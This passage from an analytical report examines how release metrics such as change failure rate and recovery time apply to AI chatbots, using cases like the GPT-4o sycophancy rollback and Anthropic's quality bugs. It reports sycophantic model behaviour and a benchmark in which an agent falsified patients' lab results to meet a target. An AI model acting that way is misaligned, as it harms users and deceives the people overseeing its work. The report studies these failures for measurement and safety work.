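| New model raises the background rate by half | 4 | 10% | 0.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |

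Splitting each release into two smaller ones, each with half the risk, cuts the change failure rate from 10% to 5% but prevents no incidents, as with the ticket website's smaller batches. Better testing also cuts the rate to 5% and does prevent some incidents, but a manager who sees only the rate can't tell which change caused the drop. If use doubles, or a new model is slightly more dangerous in every conversation, incidents rise a lot while the change failure rate stays at 10%.

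The last row is the most worrying. The new model may deploy without errors and never need a rollback, so the company would record a successful release even though the model would add one incident a month for as long as people used it.

The balance between the two sources of incidents depends on how many conversations the product handles. At these rates, they contribute equally at 20 million conversations a month. A chatbot with one million would have 0.4 incidents from releases and 0.02 from the background, so its release figures would be a fairly good guide to its incidents. Release figures are least informative for the most popular products, where incidents could harm the most people.

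The part of the formula about releases has some support from ordinary software. Honeycomb, which sells tools for monitoring software, had about 18.5 incidents a quarter in 2024. *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that the company increased its merges to about 2.5 times the baseline with AI coding tools. Incidents grew less than merges at first, rising to 32 in the first quarter of 2026, or 1.7 times the 2024 rate. In the second quarter there were 53, or 2.9 times the 2024 rate, although merges had stayed roughly flat after adjusting for unusual weeks. Honeycomb concludes that incidents grow roughly in proportion to the volume of change.

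This evidence comes from one company over two quarters, during which the company also hired engineers and reorganised their work. It mainly concerns failures of the company's own software, so it can't be used to estimate a background rate for harmful chatbot answers. It does suggest that a company shipping much more code should expect more service incidents, even if each change is no riskier.

### Whether frequent releases are safer

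The formula does not show whether releasing more often makes each release safer. DORA thinks it can, because frequent releases tend to be small, and Harvey's guide recommends making every change as small as possible. If a company splits one release into ten and can test each part better than the whole, total risk falls. If it only divides the same work into smaller releases, as in the table, total risk stays the same. If it skips tests to keep up, total risk rises.

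Khomh and colleagues compared versions of Mozilla's Firefox browser from before and after its 2011 move to rapid releases. The rapid-release versions had no more bugs after release, and developers fixed them faster, according to *Is It Safe to Uplift This Patch?* (2017). However, users ran into critical problems sooner after starting the program, as *Does the duration of rapid release cycles affect the bug handling activity?* (2021) notes. That paper also describes a study of 72,114 Firefox issue reports, which found that developers fixed issues faster under rapid releases but the fixes took longer to be released.

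*Towards Release Strategy Optimization for Apps in Google Play* (2017) is more sceptical. It notes that Firefox's developers fixed a smaller proportion of bugs under the rapid schedule, that frequent releases leave less time for testing, and that direct evidence of better quality was lacking. All this research is old and concerns software that crashes visibly. It gives no strong reason to fear frequent releases, but it doesn't show that they reduce harm.

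Incidents can also cause releases. In July 2025, xAI edited Grok's instructions over a weekend, updated the code on Monday, removed a line on Tuesday and then reworked the system to prevent a repeat. At least two of these changes were repairs. On a plot of xAI's releases against its incidents, that week would appear to show that frequent releases are dangerous, even though an incident prompted some of them. *Is It Safe to Uplift This Patch?* warns that urgent fixes upset the balance between new work and quality and could themselves introduce further faults.

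The small-batch argument is also weaker for AI because a small edit can have a large effect. A few lines of instructions were enough to make Grok praise Hitler. A programmer who changes the colour of a button on the ticket website can be fairly confident that the payment system will still work, but training a model further on one subject can affect its answers on others. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which further training on entirely harmless data eroded a model's safety training.

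Small changes are still easier to diagnose. In July, xAI could find the harmful lines by removing instructions and testing again, but a new set of weights has no equivalent lines to remove.

### New models as large batches

A new model is the hardest case for the small-batch argument. The company can release it to 1% of users first, but those users get every change from the old model at once. The company can't deploy an improvement in mathematics separately from a change in how the model handles medical questions.

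Small risks would matter less if each new model were reliably safer than the last. Several studies have tested whether this is true by giving successive versions the same problems.

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, used 726 prompts, half of them with images, that professional testers had written to provoke harmful answers. Claude Sonnet 3.5 gave harmful answers to fewer than 3% of them, while its successor, Sonnet 4.5, did so for 19% to 20%. The rate for OpenAI's GPT models also rose, from between 4% and 7% for GPT-4o to between 26% and 27% for GPT-5. Mistral's Pixtral and Alibaba's Qwen models improved slightly. The paper's summary gives much smaller rises, of 8% for GPT and 10% for Claude, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused far fewer requests outright, so some of the increase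 may be a side effect of making them more helpful.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested agents under pressure to meet a target. In one of its 40 scenarios, an agent has to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial but finds only 30. One model altered the laboratory results of 25 other patients so that they would qualify. The rate of such misconduct rose from the older version to the newer in four of nine model families and fell in the other five. Only two changes were clearly larger than chance would explain, and both were increases, from 40.0% to 62.8% for Grok and from 6.3% to 21.2% for GPT. In three other families, the misconduct became less severe.

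Other tests had more reassuring results. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that newer models generally committed fewer safety violations when controlling a robot carer. The improvement was consistent for Claude and GPT, the two families that got worse in the study by Ford and colleagues. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that models from one family behave more like each other than like models from other families, even across generations. On a test about demographic groups, for example, Meta's Llama models refused 6.6% of requests in an early version and 8.6% in a later one, and both rarely produced unsafe text.

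The disagreement probably arises because the tests cover different dangers. A model may have become better at refusing a dangerous order to a robot and worse at resisting a trick question with a picture. None of these results can serve directly as a background rate in the formula, because the tests deliberately provoke bad behaviour. Li and colleagues say that their benchmark cannot estimate how often incidents happen in deployment.

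A company should therefore count model launches separately from prompt edits and serving changes, rather than treating a new model as one release among 32, and test each launch for changes in behaviour. A single overall score may miss such changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained two models on medical advice that included known proportions of subtly harmful advice. The resulting change was concentrated in particular kinds of behaviour, and an average across all the tests would have missed it.

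## Deciding which incidents a release caused

After counting its releases, a company has to work out how many failed. On the ticket website this is usually quick. When a deployment breaks the checkout page, an engineer sees that the errors began with that deployment, rolls it back and records one failed deployment.

This record depends on four steps. A release goes out, someone notices a problem, someone judges it to be a failure, and someone ties it to the release. If any of the last three steps goes wrong, the failure never reaches the change failure rate:

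recorded failures = actual failures × share noticed × share judged to be failures × share tied to the right release

Suppose a chatbot company makes 200 releases in a year, and 20 of them make the chatbot's answers more harmful, for a true failure rate of 10%. The company notices 12 of the 20, judges 9 of those to be failures, and ties 6 of the 9 to the right release, so it reports a rate of 3%. The company can also push the reported rate up by blaming a release for a problem that already existed.

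### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

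The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them with several "reward signals", and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its shorter account, OpenAI had blamed only a focus on short-term feedback.

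Before launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, however, said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI had to weigh the good results against a few testers' concerns, and it decided to launch.

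Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe that choice in more detail, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Users in the A/B test were more likely to come back to the new version every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought this version was too eager to keep conversations going, and three employees said that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but in both, people sensed a problem before launch and OpenAI gave more weight to the metrics.

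Users complained almost immediately. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It edited the system prompt late that night to limit the damage and began a full rollback on Monday 28 April.

OpenAI then concluded that no launch is "small" and changed its launch process. It said it would treat personality, deception and similar problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. It was adding tests for sycophancy, planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

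*2nd May 2025* (Willison, 2025) compared OpenAI's longer account to a good outage report, except that the fault was in the AI's personality. The DORA metrics fit this case fairly well. The update was one failed deployment, and the prompt edit and the rollback were two unplanned deployments. All four steps happened within days, largely because the flattery was crude enough that people mocked it publicly.

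The metrics are less accurate for the update before it. OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had posted that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and the March update was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept the March version to avoid losing its gains in maths, science and coding. Nobody intervened immediately to fix the March update, so under DORA's definition it was a successful deployment.

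### One failure in five

OpenAI says it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. If the April update was one of the five and the only failure, the change failure rate was 20%. But OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list six updates to the model from August 2024 to April 2025. OpenAI may have meant five earlier updates plus the April one, or it may have left out the September 2024 update, which was about uploaded files and memory. It is also unclear whether the March update should count as a failure.

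| Updates counted | Failures counted | Change failure rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | April | 20% | 0.5% to 72% |
| 6 | April | 17% | 0.4% to 64% |
| 5 | March and April | 40% | 5% to 85% |
| 6 | March and April | 33% | 4% to 78% |

The intervals show which underlying failure rates are compatible with the record. The chance of seeing at least one failure in five updates is 2.5% if each update has a 0.5% chance of failing, and the chance of seeing no more than one is also 2.5% if each has a 72% chance of failing. Any rate between 0.5% and 72% is reasonably compatible with one failure in five, so five updates are too few to distinguish a very good release process from a very bad one.

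Even these intervals are probably too narrow. They were calculated as if each update had the same chance of failing, independently of the others, but the March and April updates may well have shared a cause.

A spotless record isn't much more informative. After 20 updates without a failure, the exact interval still runs from 0% to 17%.

It is harder still to show that a company has improved. Suppose it wants to demonstrate that its failure rate has fallen from 20% to 10%. By the usual conventions, it accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of releases it needs is roughly:

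releases in each period = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the old and new failure rates, and 7.84 comes from the two conventions. With rates of 0.2 and 0.1, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01 = 196, or about 200 releases before the improvement and another 200 after it. At five or six major updates a year, each period would last 33 to 40 years, whereas OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT after 21 months.

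A company can reach 200 releases much sooner by counting prompt edits and serving changes, but most of these are low-risk, so including them lowers the failure rate and makes a change in it harder to detect. The hypothetical chatbot company, with 32 releases in a month and a failure rate of 3.1%, would need about 1,500 releases in each period to show that it had halved the rate, and each period would last nearly four years.

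### Problems that surface late or not at all

Faults that produce no error message can go unnoticed for weeks. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 thought before answering on two of its settings, and accidentally reduced it on a third. It restored the third setting on 4 February, according to its release notes. Until then, people who asked for extended thinking got less of it but still received an answer every time.

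Monitoring can help, but a company has to decide in advance what to monitor. In June 2025 OpenAI rolled back a version of o4-mini, a smaller model, less than a week after deploying it, because automated tools had detected an increase in "content flags". In early 2025, however, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. One of the first warnings came in March, when strangers emailed Altman about their incredible conversations with ChatGPT.

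Some problems also grow too slowly for anyone to blame one release. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI looked into it but wasn't alarmed. Months later, with GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed an even bigger increase, and the company found that a "Nerdy" personality option produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". A reward signal meant to encourage that personality had favoured answers that mentioned such creatures, and the habit had then spread to answers given without that personality.

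By the time OpenAI found the cause, it had already started training GPT-5.5, which also mentioned goblins unusually often. A harmful habit, such as encouraging people to stop taking their medication, could have spread in the same way. It isn't obvious which release OpenAI should then have recorded as the failure, since the faulty training signal had influenced several. The most sensible answer is to count every release that made the behaviour clearly more common, and to correct the figures for earlier months once the cause is known. A company that doesn't revise its figures after each quarter ends will leave these releases out.

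### Deciding what counts as a failure

The "immediate intervention" test in Harvey's guide works when everyone agrees that a checkout page is broken, but it is less useful when a release does what the company intended and users dislike the result.

In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium. The high setting sometimes took so long that the program appeared frozen. In the company's tests, medium was much faster and only slightly less intelligent. Anthropic explained the change to users, who soon complained that the tool felt less intelligent. After about a month, the company reversed the decision, which *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* calls "the wrong tradeoff".

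The change had no bug, and the intervention wasn't immediate. One manager could fairly record it as a failure and another as a product decision that the company later revised. There will be many such disputes about safety. If a new version refuses fewer harmless medical questions but gives slightly more bad advice, DORA's definition doesn't help anyone decide whether the release failed.

### Several changes at once

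The change in Claude Code's reasoning was the first of three that made the tool worse within seven weeks. On 26 March, while that change was still in effect, Anthropic released an update meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away. Because of a bug, it kept clearing the reasoning on every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, six days after fixing that bug, the company added an instruction to keep answers short, which made Claude's code worse. It launched Opus 4.7 the same day, so a programmer who noticed the decline could easily have blamed the new model.

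Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. Two unrelated experiments also made the reasoning bug harder to find, and one hid it in most staff sessions. The company found the harmful instruction by removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and running a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. It credits users who sent specific examples with making the fixes possible.

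In hindsight, Anthropic had three faulty releases. Someone who matched complaints to releases by date might have blamed only one release, possibly the wrong one.

OpenAI bundled several changes into one GPT-4o release, and each had looked fine alone. To count a release as a failure in its change failure rate, a company only has to establish that the release as a whole caused the damage, not which change was responsible. Identifying the change matters for preventing a repeat.

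### Misuse without a release

Some incidents start with a user's actions rather than the company's. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan et al., 2025) describes a malicious user who bypassed a Microsoft image service's limit on batch size. Engineers blocked the user and started enforcing the limit properly. The weakness already existed, so it would be wrong to attribute the incident to whatever Microsoft had released that week.

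Some misuse is related to a release, though. If fraudsters have been asking a chatbot for scam letters for a year and a new version starts writing them, the release has changed how the chatbot responds to the same request. A company can distinguish this from misuse unrelated to a release only by checking how the old version would have responded.

### Two studies of incidents in AI services

The best evidence on how companies notice AI failures comes from Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models for business customers. Chen and colleagues used its records to compare incidents in generative AI services from June 2020 to February 2024 with an equal number from its other cloud services.

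| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people found, not monitors | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among incidents that monitors reported | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among incidents that people reported | 6.6% | 4.8% |

The monitors for AI services missed more real problems and raised more false alarms than those for other services, partly because the AI services were new. Almost half were still in development or preview, and Microsoft had adapted many of their monitors from other kinds of service. The gap may therefore have narrowed since 2024, but some of it probably comes from the product itself, because a monitor can easily count errors and delays, whereas users often had to report bad answers themselves.

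Among the severe incidents in the study that had a detailed explanation of the cause, 14.5% involved a service that returned invalid output without an error. This group consisted of poor answers (10.7% of these severe incidents) and content filters that let harmful material through or blocked acceptable material (3.8%). Slow or failing services accounted for 49.8%. The remaining 35.7% were "deployment failures", which here include cases DORA wouldn't count, such as a customer's model failing to go live.

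The cause categories don't show which incidents a release caused either. The largest were infrastructure problems (27.2%), configuration (24.5%) and bugs in code (21.5%). A configuration problem may result from yesterday's change or from an old setting that worked until traffic surged. Bad output doesn't identify the cause, because a faulty graphics chip can also make a model produce gibberish. Engineers resolved 15.2% of the severe incidents with a rollback. Releases presumably caused most of those, and probably caused others that engineers repaired with a new fix.

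*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers a later period than the first study and a narrower set of problems. Inference is running a trained model to produce answers. The paper, written by Microsoft engineers, sorts 156 severe incidents at the company from April to June 2025 into four categories.

| Category | Incidents | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
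| Infrastructure failures | 31 | 20% | Faulty machines, wrong deployment templates |
| Model configuration failures | 25 | 16% | Missing or wrong request headers, invalid output |
| Inference engine failures | 94 | 60% | Timeouts, exhausted capacity, crashes |
| Operational failures | 6 | 4% | Rollout problems, badly set alerts |

Monitors detected about 74% of these incidents, compared with 61.7% in the earlier study, but the samples are too different to show that monitoring improved.

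The engineers labelled the incidents using a written rulebook. If an incident had several causes, they were to choose the one mentioned first in the summary. When they labelled 31 of the incidents a second time, about 90% of the labels matched. This is encouraging for classifying AI incidents consistently, though the matching labels could still be wrong.

Both studies are mostly about service incidents. All of the 156 incidents have an HTTP error code, the number a server returns when a request fails, and the researchers processed no prompts or answers. If a chatbot tells a patient to stop taking medication, the server still returns the code for success, so the incident would not have appeared in this data. Chen and colleagues do include bad output, but their detailed analysis covers only severe incidents, which typically disrupted service for many customers. An incident in which a chatbot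 badly harmed one person might not have qualified. Neither study counts safety incidents or releases, so a change failure rate for safety can't be calculated from either.

In 75 of the 156 severe incidents in Ranganathan and colleagues' study, engineers took no action or only kept watch, usually because the problem was temporary or fixed itself. A strict reading of DORA's definition would leave out such an incident even if a release had caused it. That is defensible when a slow server recovers, but a person who acts on dangerous advice may still be harmed after the server is working again. A safety version of the metric should therefore count any release that caused harm, whether or not anyone intervened.

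### A workable classification

A company can make its judgements more consistent by giving every incident one of four labels.

| Label | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Caused by the release | The problem appears with the new version and disappears, or becomes much rarer, with the old version under the same conditions |
| Exposed by the release | The old version has the same weakness, but the release brought the users, traffic or data that triggered it |
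| Unrelated | The old version has the same problem, and the release didn't affect the conditions |
| Undetermined | Nobody can make the comparison, or the result is unclear |

Ordinary software also needs the label for exposed weaknesses. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of how companies respond to software incidents, attributes ten incidents to deployments. In two of them, the deployment pushed the system past an existing limit, and the study notes that these two could have gone in a different category. An AI equivalent would be a chatbot that has always handled questions about self-harm badly and then gains a feature that attracts many teenagers. The company should not ignore the connection, even though the feature didn't create the weakness.

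Comparing versions takes many attempts, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a chatbot gives a user dangerous advice, and the company runs the same conversation 200 times on each version. The old version gives dangerous advice 4 times (2%) and the new one 30 times (15%). The release clearly made the problem worse, and about 87% of the new version's dangerous answers would not have occurred with the old one. The company should label the incident as caused by the release, even though the old version sometimes gave dangerous advice too. If the counts were 4 and 6, the difference could easily be chance. More attempts might resolve the question, but until then the company should label the incident "undetermined".

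To do this, a company has to keep old versions usable, along with their system prompts, filters and settings. It also needs the conversation, which the user may have deleted or may not want to share. Two people should label each incident separately and discuss any disagreement.

The most serious incidents can be among the hardest to classify. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began talking with ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died by suicide in April. OpenAI had released its sycophantic update on 27 March, which may have made the conversations more dangerous. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. That weakness need not have come from any particular update. The dates don't show which explanation is right, so without a careful comparison of versions over equally long conversations,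 the incident should be classified as "undetermined".

Journalists found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people were hospitalized and three died. Even if one update had caused all of them, that update would count as only one failed release.

### What to do with the undetermined incidents

How a company counts undetermined incidents can change the rate more than any improvement in safety. Suppose a company makes 40 releases in a quarter and learns of 12 incidents, each following a different release. It finds that releases caused three of the incidents and exposed two, that three were unrelated, and that four are undetermined.

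| Treatment | Failed releases | Change failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the undetermined incidents | 3 | 7.5% |
| Assume they divide like the other eight | 4.5 | 11.3% |
| Count them all as caused by releases | 7 | 17.5% |
| Count them all, plus the exposed ones | 9 | 22.5% |

The assumption in the second row is doubtful. Releases that do obvious damage are easy to identify, so the undetermined group may contain a larger share of the subtle failures that matter most for safety.

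Leaving out the undetermined group is worse, because the company can then improve its rate by investigating less, and anyone whose bonus depends on the rate has a reason to do that. If investigators had run out of time and moved two of the three incidents with known causes into the undetermined group, the rate in the first row would have fallen from 7.5% to 2.5%, although the releases and the harm were the same. The rate in the third row would have stayed at 17.5%.

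A company should therefore publish both figures, 7.5% and 17.5% in this example, along with the number of undetermined incidents. It should report exposed incidents separately because they need a different remedy. The range between the two figures doesn't account for chance, which has a large effect with only 40 releases. The exact 95% confidence interval starts at 1.6% for three failures and ends at 33% for seven.

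## Timing the recovery from a bad release

Once a company knows which releases failed, it can time its recovery from each one. On the ticket website, errors begin soon after a bad deployment and stop when an engineer rolls it back, so the recovery time is easy to measure. A chatbot can give bad advice for weeks before anyone notices, and its recovery time then depends mainly on when the company starts counting.

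### Seven moments in a recovery

Suppose a chatbot company edits its system prompt, and the edit makes the chatbot more likely to tell patients to stop taking their medication.

| Moment | What happens | When |
|---|---|---|
| Fault introduced | The new prompt goes live | Monday 1 June, 9:00 |
| First harm | A patient follows the advice and falls ill | Tuesday 2 June, 9:00 |
| Detection | An employee reads a complaint and sees the problem | Thursday 11 June, 9:00 |
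| Acknowledgement | An engineer takes charge of the incident | Thursday 11 June, 9:30 |
| Mitigation | The company restores the old prompt for new conversations | Thursday 11 June, 11:00 |
| Full removal | The last conversation with the bad prompt ends | Friday 12 June, 11:00 |
| Public explanation | The company publishes what went wrong | Thursday 18 June, 9:00 |

The company mitigated the fault two hours after detecting it and 242 hours (ten days and two hours) after it was introduced. Both figures are correct, but a company that reports only the first will look excellent at recovery.

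The two-hour figure also doesn't reflect the improvement that would help patients most, which is noticing the problem sooner. If the company had noticed it a week earlier and worked at the same pace, the longer interval would have fallen from 242 hours to 74, but the shorter one would still have been two hours.

DORA doesn't specify when recovery time starts. Read literally, the definition Harvey gives runs from the deployment until the service works again, which would include slow detection, but it doesn't state a starting point. Neither does Datadog's *DORA Metrics*, the documentation of a widely used monitoring product. Apache DevLake's *DORA*, the documentation of an open-source dashboard, does state one. In its example, a deployment finishes at 10:00 and causes an incident at 10:20, which the team resolves at 11:00. DevLake measures from the deployment and gets 60 minutes, while a tool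 that measures from the incident would get 40.

Starting the recovery clock 20 minutes earlier or later hardly matters for a ticket website. But when a fault goes unnoticed for weeks, the choice of starting point can affect the measured recovery time more than anything the engineers do.

### Anthropic's three bugs in 2025

The infrastructure bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025 are a good test, because Anthropic published unusually detailed dates. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three separate faults in the systems that serve the model. (A postmortem is a written account of an incident and its causes.)

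The first fault, which began on 5 August, sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company distributed traffic increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. The second fault was a misconfiguration that occasionally made Claude produce very unlikely text, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer. The third came from new code for choosing the next word, which exposed a flaw in a compiler, the software that translates programs into machine instructions. An earlier workaround had been hiding that flaw.

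The table uses 29 August, when complaints rose sharply, as an approximate detection date because Anthropic doesn't give the exact day it noticed the decline. Users complained from early August, but the company at first attributed the complaints to normal variation and began to investigate only in late August. Some of the other dates come from *Model output quality* (2025), the incident's entry on Anthropic's status page.

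| Fault | Introduced | Fixed | Share of traffic | Days from introduction | Days from 29 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | 4 September | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, later up to 16% | 30 | 6 |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | 2 September | Not published | 8 | 4 |
| Faulty choice of words | 26 August | 5 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | Not published | 10 to 17 | 7 to 14 |

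With the earlier fix date for the third fault, recovery took an average of 16 days from when a fault was introduced, but less than six from when it was detected. Measuring from detection leaves out almost two thirds of the time during which users were getting worse answers.

The fix dates also understate the recovery time. The status page described the routing fault as resolved on 9 September, but the fix didn't reach all of Anthropic's own platform until 16 September and took longer on Amazon's cloud. If recovery means full removal, this first fault lasted at least 42 days.

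Anthropic's evaluations missed all three faults. The routing fault affected few requests at first, and it tended to hit the same users repeatedly because follow-up messages usually went to the same server, so most users saw nothing wrong. The corrupted output was sporadic, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a stray word didn't necessarily lower a test score. The third fault came and went with the technical settings of each request, so a prompt that failed once could work the next time. Anthropic's privacy rules are worth keeping, but they slowed detection by limiting engineers' access to users' conversations, which made complaints harder to investigate.

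Timing from introduction also has a weakness, because it counts every day equally. Suppose the routing fault affected 0.8% of requests for 24 days and an average of 8% for the last six. (The 8% is invented, because Anthropic published only the peak.) With steady traffic, about 70% of the affected requests would fall in those six days, a fifth of the period. The number of affected conversations is a better measure of how much harm a fault could have done, and a company should publish it alongside the dates.

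Anthropic notices ordinary errors far sooner. On 16 June 2026, about 10% of requests to several Claude models began to fail at 17:23 UTC, and the company posted a notice six minutes later (Anthropic, *Elevated errors across many models*, 2026). In a similar incident that September, it posted a notice after seven minutes (Anthropic, *Elevated errors for multiple models*, 2026). Both incidents were over within two hours.

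Some quality problems fall between these extremes. Willison (2025) reports in *Anthropic status* that an earlier bug in 2025 affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours.

If a company averages recovery times for outages and quality faults together, the many quick recoveries from outages will obscure how slowly it detects bad answers. It should report the two separately.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

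After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic promised to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on its live systems. Seven months later, its tests had again missed changes that users noticed. The three changes that made Claude Code worse took 34, 15 and 4 days to reverse, an average of nearly 18 days.

This is no better than the 16 days of 2025, but three faults in each period are too few to show a trend, and the faults differ in kind. The slowest recovery, from the lower reasoning default, was slow partly because of a disagreement about what users wanted. Anthropic first tried making the setting more visible so that users could raise it themselves, but most left it unchanged.

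The 15-day fault was the bug that repeatedly cleared Claude's reasoning. It had passed human and AI reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When it later had two of its models review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but the older Opus 4.6 didn't. Better review tools may therefore prevent some of these faults, but a test on a known bug doesn't show how many unknown ones a tool would find.

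This case also shows a problem with starting the clock when an investigation opens. Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March, before two of the three faults existed. Using that date for all three would mean timing the last fault from more than a month before it went live. Each fault needs its own start time, which the company can usually determine only in retrospect.

Press coverage is an even worse guide to recovery time. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported on the complaints on 14 April. By then Anthropic had reversed the first change and fixed the second, but had not yet made the third. It published its explanation on 23 April, 50 days after the first change.

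A company could also forget to time the first two intervals because nobody was calling the problem an incident yet. It is sensible to go back after each investigation, fill in as many of the seven moments as possible, and mark any estimates.

### Recovery times on public status pages

Most AI companies publish less than Anthropic did in these two cases, but many have a status page that lists current and past problems. For *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) collected every report posted through August 2024 on the status pages of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI. The reports cover eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, and the OpenAI and Anthropic APIs, through which other software uses their models.

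The pages follow a common sequence. A company posts "investigating" when it starts work on a problem, "identified" when it knows the cause, "monitoring" when a fix is in place, and "resolved" when it is satisfied that the fix works. It occasionally adds a postmortem. Chu and colleagues measured recovery from "investigating" to "resolved", so their recovery times start no earlier than detection.

They illustrate the sequence with a ChatGPT outage on 10 April 2024. User complaints on DownDetector, a site that collects them, began to climb at about 17:30. OpenAI started to investigate at 17:56, found the cause at 20:39, fixed it at 20:49 and declared the problem resolved at 20:56. The official recovery time was 3 hours, or almost three and a half hours counting from the rise in complaints. Finding the cause took 2 hours and 43 minutes, and the repair took 10 minutes. OpenAI published its explanation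 171 hours after resolving the outage.

OpenAI published postmortems for only 29 of its 365 incident reports, and Anthropic for only 2 of its 141. Without a postmortem, outsiders usually can't tell whether a release caused the problem, and therefore whether DORA's recovery time should include it.

The table gives the mean and the median for five of the services. The median is the middle value when the incidents are sorted by length.

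| Service | Mean recovery (hours) | Median recovery (hours) | Mean time between failures (days) | Median time between failures (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | 2.56 | 1.23 | 5.64 | 1.99 |
| Anthropic API | 2.81 | 0.77 | 5.22 | 2.09 |
| ChatGPT | 3.64 | 1.32 | 4.01 | 2.04 |
| Claude | 3.16 | 0.93 | 4.79 | 1.74 |
| Character.AI | 3.95 | 1.00 | 8.74 | 3.94 |

OpenAI's API had a shorter mean recovery time than Anthropic's, but Anthropic's had a much shorter median. Similarly, ChatGPT failed more often than Claude by the mean but less often by the median. Chu and colleagues' conclusion that ChatGPT fails less often depends on their choice to base the headline comparison on medians.

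The reversal in recovery times occurs because Anthropic had a larger share of very short incidents and also a slightly larger share of very long ones. It resolved 37% of its incidents within half an hour, compared with 20% for OpenAI, but 7.7% of its incidents lasted more than a day, compared with 6.0% for OpenAI. The long incidents raise the mean but barely affect the median.

Measured recovery time also depends on when the clock stops. In ChatGPT's incidents, 68% of the recovery time fell between putting a fix in place and declaring the problem resolved. Chu and colleagues think this points to slow deployment of fixes. It may also reflect caution, because a careful company watches a fix for longer before calling it a success. During the April outage, complaints fell sharply as soon as the fix went out, which suggests that many users had a working service before the incident was declared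 over.

Many reports also lack the necessary timestamps. Only about one in six had timestamps for all four main stages, and 62 had only the final "resolved". If a company hadn't posted "investigating", the researchers measured recovery from the earliest stage it had posted, which makes some recoveries look shorter than they were. Status pages also leave out whole incidents, and they mostly cover service incidents, so these figures are little help in judging how fast any of the companies recovers from harmful answers.

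### Why average recovery times mislead

Recovery times typically include many short incidents and a few very long ones, and the long ones dominate the mean. Suppose the ticket website has ten failed deployments in a year. It recovers from nine of them in half an hour each and from the tenth in 40 hours. The mean is 4.45 hours, which is not close to any of the ten recovery times. If the team then halves its nine ordinary recoveries to 15 minutes, the mean falls by only 5%. If it instead changes nothing but happens not to have a 40-hour incident the following year, the mean falls by almost 90%.

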